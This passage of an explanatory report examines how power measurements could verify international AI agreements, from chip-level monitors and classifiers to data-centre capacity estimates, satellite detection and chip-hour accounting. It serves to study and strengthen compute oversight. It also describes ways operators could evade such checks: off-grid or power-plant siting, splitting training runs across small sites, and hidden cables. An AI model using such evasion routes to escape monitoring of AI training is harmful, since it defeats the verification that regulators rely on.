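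Recordings from a single day are not enough. In a smaller test, a reference made from about four minutes of token generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, and 11% of the rest of the run it came from. Inspectors would need to return for several sessions. An operator that serves many models would also have far more work to record than Kimpson did.

A classifier doesn't need a reference on each chip, but it also has trouble with unfamiliar work. Kimpson fitted two classifiers of Gargiulo and Kulp's design to their published recordings, then applied both to the new recordings. The one fitted to more varied examples of training labelled all of the declared prompt processing as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it, but missed one of the undeclared training runs entirely.

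An alarm from a classifier means that the work looks like training, while one from the signature check means only that the work doesn't look like what was declared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. It also flagged a run that performed all the steps of training but discarded every update, so that no model was trained. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules.

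## What can the power draw of a whole data centre show?

A monitor like Kimpson's needs a probe on every chip. A data centre's total power is much easier to obtain, because a few meters at the grid connection cover the whole building, and outsiders can often estimate its capacity from satellite pictures and building permits. This information can help an inspector locate a large site, work out how much computing it could do, or measure how much it did. But an inspector who knows where a site is and how large it is may still not know how heavily its owner uses it.

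### From the grid connection to the chip

Transformers and backup batteries lose some of the electricity a data centre draws from the grid, and cooling and lighting use some too. The rest goes to the IT equipment, which includes network switches and management machines as well as the AI servers. Inside the servers, the accelerators share the power with processors, network links and storage.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, estimates these overheads for sites that use NVIDIA's GB200 systems:

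| Factor | Ratio | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server overhead | server power ÷ GPU power | 1.53 | NVIDIA's specifications for a 72-GPU GB200 system |
| IT overhead | all IT power ÷ server power | 1.14 | NVIDIA's reference design for a GB200 cluster |
| Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) | whole-site power ÷ IT power | 1.4 | average of 1.44 (Uptime Institute) and 1.35 (SemiAnalysis) |
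| All three multiplied | whole-site power ÷ GPU power | 2.44 | |

By these figures, about 41% of a site's power reaches the GPUs. The factors are planning values for a site at its peak, not averages from a working data centre. Operators normally calculate PUE from a year's energy use, and the result can be much lower than 1.4. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. At a site with a PUE of 1.09, an inspector who assumed 1.4 would underestimate the IT equipment's power by 22%. PUE also changes with the weather, since cooling takes more electricity on hot days. The server factor varies with the machine and its load, as it did on the Brookhaven server.

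### Working back from 100 megawatts

Suppose a site full of GB200s draws 100 megawatts when everything runs at its maximum. Dividing by 1.4 leaves 71.4 megawatts for IT equipment. Dividing that by 1.14 leaves 62.7 for the servers, and dividing by 1.53 leaves 41.0 for the GPUs. At 1,200 watts each, that is enough for about 34,000 GPUs.

Other figures give different counts. In an older Epoch AI dataset, the calculated power need of a planned French site with 500,000 GB200 GPUs is 1,201 megawatts, while the reported capacity is 1,000. At those ratios, 100 megawatts would support about 42,000 GPUs by the calculated figure or 50,000 by the reported one. A GB200 is strictly a module containing two GPUs, but industry sources usually count the GPUs, so confusing the two would make an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

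In the same dataset, each GPU has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit formats and twice that in 8-bit formats. In a day, 34,000 of them could do at most 7.4 × 10^24 operations in 16 bits, or 1.5 × 10^25 in 8 bits. The actual number depends on utilisation, which can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The site would do 1.3 × 10^25 operations a day at 90% utilisation in 8 bits, but 7 × 10^22 at 1% in 16 bits, about 180 times fewer.

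The next table starts from 16-bit work at 34% utilisation, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 operations a day, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Values tried | Operations per day | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.09 to 1.4 | 2.5–3.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2.5–5.0 × 10^24 | 2 |
| Utilisation, if the site is known to be training | 20% to 50% | 1.5–3.7 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
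| Type of chip | Huawei chips today to Google chips in 2028 | 1.0–4.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 |
| Utilisation, for any kind of work | 1% to 90% | 0.07–6.6 × 10^24 | 90 |

Unknown utilisation widens the range by far the most. An operator is unlikely to run a whole site at 1% utilisation, since the chips are expensive, but even a fairly high power reading would not rule that out. In the test by Luo and colleagues, two GPUs generating text for one user at a time drew about 70% of their rated power at less than 1% utilisation.

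If the inspector knows that the site is training models, the type of chip becomes the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates about 840 per megawatt for a Google site in Nebraska, and projects about 2,300 by late 2028 as newer chips arrive. An inspector who has visited the site or seen its purchase records could remove most of this uncertainty.

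### Contracted, installed and actual power

News reports often give a data centre's size in megawatts without saying what the number measures. Contracted capacity is the power a supplier has agreed to provide. Installed capacity is the power the equipment already on the site can use. Actual draw is the power a meter records, and it is the only one of the three that reflects how heavily the chips are used.

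Announced plans are less certain than any of these. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021 and compares their progress with the original proposals.

In 2019, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity was Summit, at 13 megawatts. As of November 2026, the largest site is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of installed IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle is due to reach 1,925 megawatts in 2028, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin 2,263. These site figures are not meter readings, and they exclude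 the power used for cooling.

A site's installed capacity also depends on whichever part is in shortest supply. Epoch AI predicts that the finished Colossus 2 will have enough electrical equipment for about 1,500 megawatts of IT power but enough permanent cooling for only about 1,390, so the site would need mobile coolers to use all its power.

Even a rough capacity figure leaves little doubt that the biggest sites could train a model above the legal thresholds. If Colossus 2 already has as many chips per megawatt as planned for the finished site, it has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Running 16-bit work, these would perform 10^26 operations in about three days at 34% utilisation, or about three and a half months at 1%. Capacity cannot show whether a site has trained such a model, because several customers may share the site and one company may run many jobs there at once.

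### What working clusters draw

To estimate actual draw from installed capacity, an inspector without a meter needs to know what share of its allotted power a cluster normally uses. In 2023, Patel and colleagues published figures from a large cloud provider's production clusters. Inference clusters peaked at about 80% of their provisioned power, the amount the provider had reserved for them. For training clusters, the study's introduction gives about 10% headroom, which implies a peak of about 90%, but the detailed results give 97%. The reason for the difference is unclear, but 97% is probably the better figure because it appears alongside the other production measurements.

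These are peaks, so average power would be lower, particularly for inference, which rises and falls with the time of day.

More recent work mostly uses models that scale up measurements of individual servers. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year of operation at two sites filled with H100 servers, leaving out cooling. When every server was in use, a 10-megawatt site running training and fine-tuning jobs drew 73% of its rated power, and a 1-megawatt inference site drew 80%. The inference figure is close to Patel's, but the training figure is much lower, probably because the simulated site ran a mixture of small jobs, none of which kept its servers near their rated power.

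In the 10-megawatt simulation, average power rose almost linearly with the share of servers in use, from 2.4 megawatts at 20% to 5.9 megawatts at 80%. Someone who knew this relationship could use the site's power to estimate how many servers were occupied, but the estimate would have the same weakness as the busy counter, since an occupied server may be doing very little arithmetic. At the inference site, going from 20% to 80% occupancy multiplied power by about 2.5 and completed requests by about four.

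Wilkins and colleagues modelled a site with 240 A100 servers, using a day of real requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud and a PUE of 1.3. Based on the equipment's ratings, the site would need 1.19 megawatts. In the simulation, its power draw peaked at 0.75 megawatts and averaged 0.63 megawatts, which is 53% of the rated figure.

Operators can use this gap to install more servers than their power supply could support at full load, a practice called oversubscription. Patel and colleagues estimated that an inference cluster could hold 30% more servers this way with very little loss of performance. In Wilkins's simulation, a row with a 600-kilowatt limit could hold 57 racks, compared with 23 if each rack were budgeted at its rated power. That comparison may overstate the gain, because the figure of 23 is based on about 6.5 kilowatts per server, while the same study's rated figure for the whole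 site works out to 3.8 kilowatts per server. At the lower rating, the row would hold 39 racks instead of 23.

A site can run more chips than its power capacity divided by a chip's rated power, because chips can run below their rated power. They often use less energy per operation when they do, so an inspector would have to allow for these extra chips to find the most computing the site could do.

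### Which errors average out

Random errors partly cancel across the thousands of machines at a large site, which is one advantage over measuring a single chip. If each of 34,000 power sensors had an independent error of about 5%, the error in their total would be about 0.03%.

Random variation in the work shrinks in the same way. In Wilkins's simulation, the standard deviation of power was 58% of the average for one server but only 13% for the whole site. If the 240 servers had varied independently, it would have fallen to about 4%. The extra variation probably comes from the daily cycle of requests, which affects all the servers together.

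The power draw of chips in a training job rises and falls together even more, because all the chips pause at the same moments. In the production clusters, training power changed by up to 37.5% of provisioned power within two seconds, compared with 9% for inference. Unless the site smooths its power draw, a single reading from a training cluster can be far from typical, but an average over several hours should still be accurate.

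A mistake that applies to every chip doesn't shrink as chips are added. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers, so an inspector who assumed 16 bits could underestimate the operations by up to half. A wrong PUE, the wrong type of chip or an unknown clock speed also causes errors that don't average out. Wilkins and colleagues similarly note that, in their own method, adding up servers reduces random errors but not a bias in the model.

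Deliberate concealment is also a shared error, because an operator who wants to hide work can use the same trick on every chip. The amount of computing that a power reading could miss on a single chip therefore does not average out across a site.

### Finding large sites

Several proposals for international agreements would use electricity to find data centres that a country has not declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among the methods that a government could use without the other side's permission. The government could obtain grid data through espionage or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. As a precedent, the paper cites economic research that compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to see whether the growth figures were exaggerated.

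Wasil and colleagues also think it should be possible to estimate a site's operations reasonably well from its energy use. They acknowledge that this approach may reveal only large violations and needs more research. Given the 90-fold range from utilisation alone, even detecting large violations seems optimistic unless the government already knows what kind of work the site does. Their proposal is more convincing as a way to find sites too large for ordinary uses.

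A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide because it needs many cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, which Epoch AI looks for in satellite pictures. From the type, number and size of the cooling units, it estimates how much heat they can remove and therefore how much IT power they can support. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

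The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, and estimated 1,500 megawatts for a building far too small to use that much. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, even though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Sites may be missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large ones that opened in 2024 or later, rather than because they are hidden. A government looking for secret sites would have a harder job, because it would often have no permits or company statements to work from.

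Other loads can hide a data centre's electricity use. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a country could put a data centre inside a power plant, so that it would not draw power from the public grid. On-site generation has the same effect, and is becoming common for reasons other than concealment. According to Uptime Intelligence, the developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid power supplies. Such a campus would not appear in grid data, though its turbines and cooling equipment would still be visible from above.

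Scher and Thiergart are more sceptical. They argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should track chips rather than data centres, because a country could spread a training run over many small sites. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. This figure seems to cover only the servers, and Epoch AI's other two factors would raise it to nearly 10 megawatts. Either way, a site of this size would be easy to overlook. They cite one estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and another that over 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI. Both estimates are at least two years old, and AI's share has probably grown since.

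At 34% utilisation, a site with 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, enough to pass the European threshold. Twenty such sites working together would have 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart think a government could afford to split a training run this way even if it raised the cost by 30%.

The problem gets worse as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a cluster that needs 100 megawatts today could be replaced in three years by one that needs about 24. If a treaty set a fixed power threshold for inspections, more computing would therefore be able to escape inspection every year. Tracking chips avoids this, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart accept that watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies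 have less reason or ability to build secret sites.

### Accounting for a known site

Once inspectors have found a site, they still need to know whether the operator has declared all the work done there, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate task from finding hidden sites. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Any one layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, and using several would protect against the failure of one.

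Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from physical measurements. One of their methods, which calibration is meant to support, estimates the number of operations by multiplying power by operations per joule and adding up the result over time. They suggest this may produce only a list of possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running a finished one. The operator would then have to show results that match one of these possibilities.

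Another method asks less of the meter, which only has to show that the chips were active. The inspector counts the hours for which they ran and compares them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

The 34,000 GPUs in the earlier example run for about 820,000 chip-hours a day. Suppose the operator truthfully declares 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and the inspector assumes that a well-run job would reach 50% utilisation. The declared work then accounts for about 560,000 chip-hours, or 68% of the total. The remaining 32% looks suspicious even though the operator hid nothing, because its software ran at 34% utilisation instead of 50%. If the inspector assumed 34% for everyone, a more efficient operator could finish the declared work early and use the remaining time for something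 else. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators to reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation.

A few ordinary electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but the inspector has to subtract the power used by cooling, processors and network equipment, which adds error. Measuring each chip separately avoids that error but could mean redesigning the servers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply. One sensor per rack would be cheaper than one per chip but would have wider margins of error.

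A meter also measures only the electricity that passes through it. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors may have to search for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors could also compare the meter's reading with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output. A building that gives off much more heat than its metered electricity could produce must be getting power from another source.
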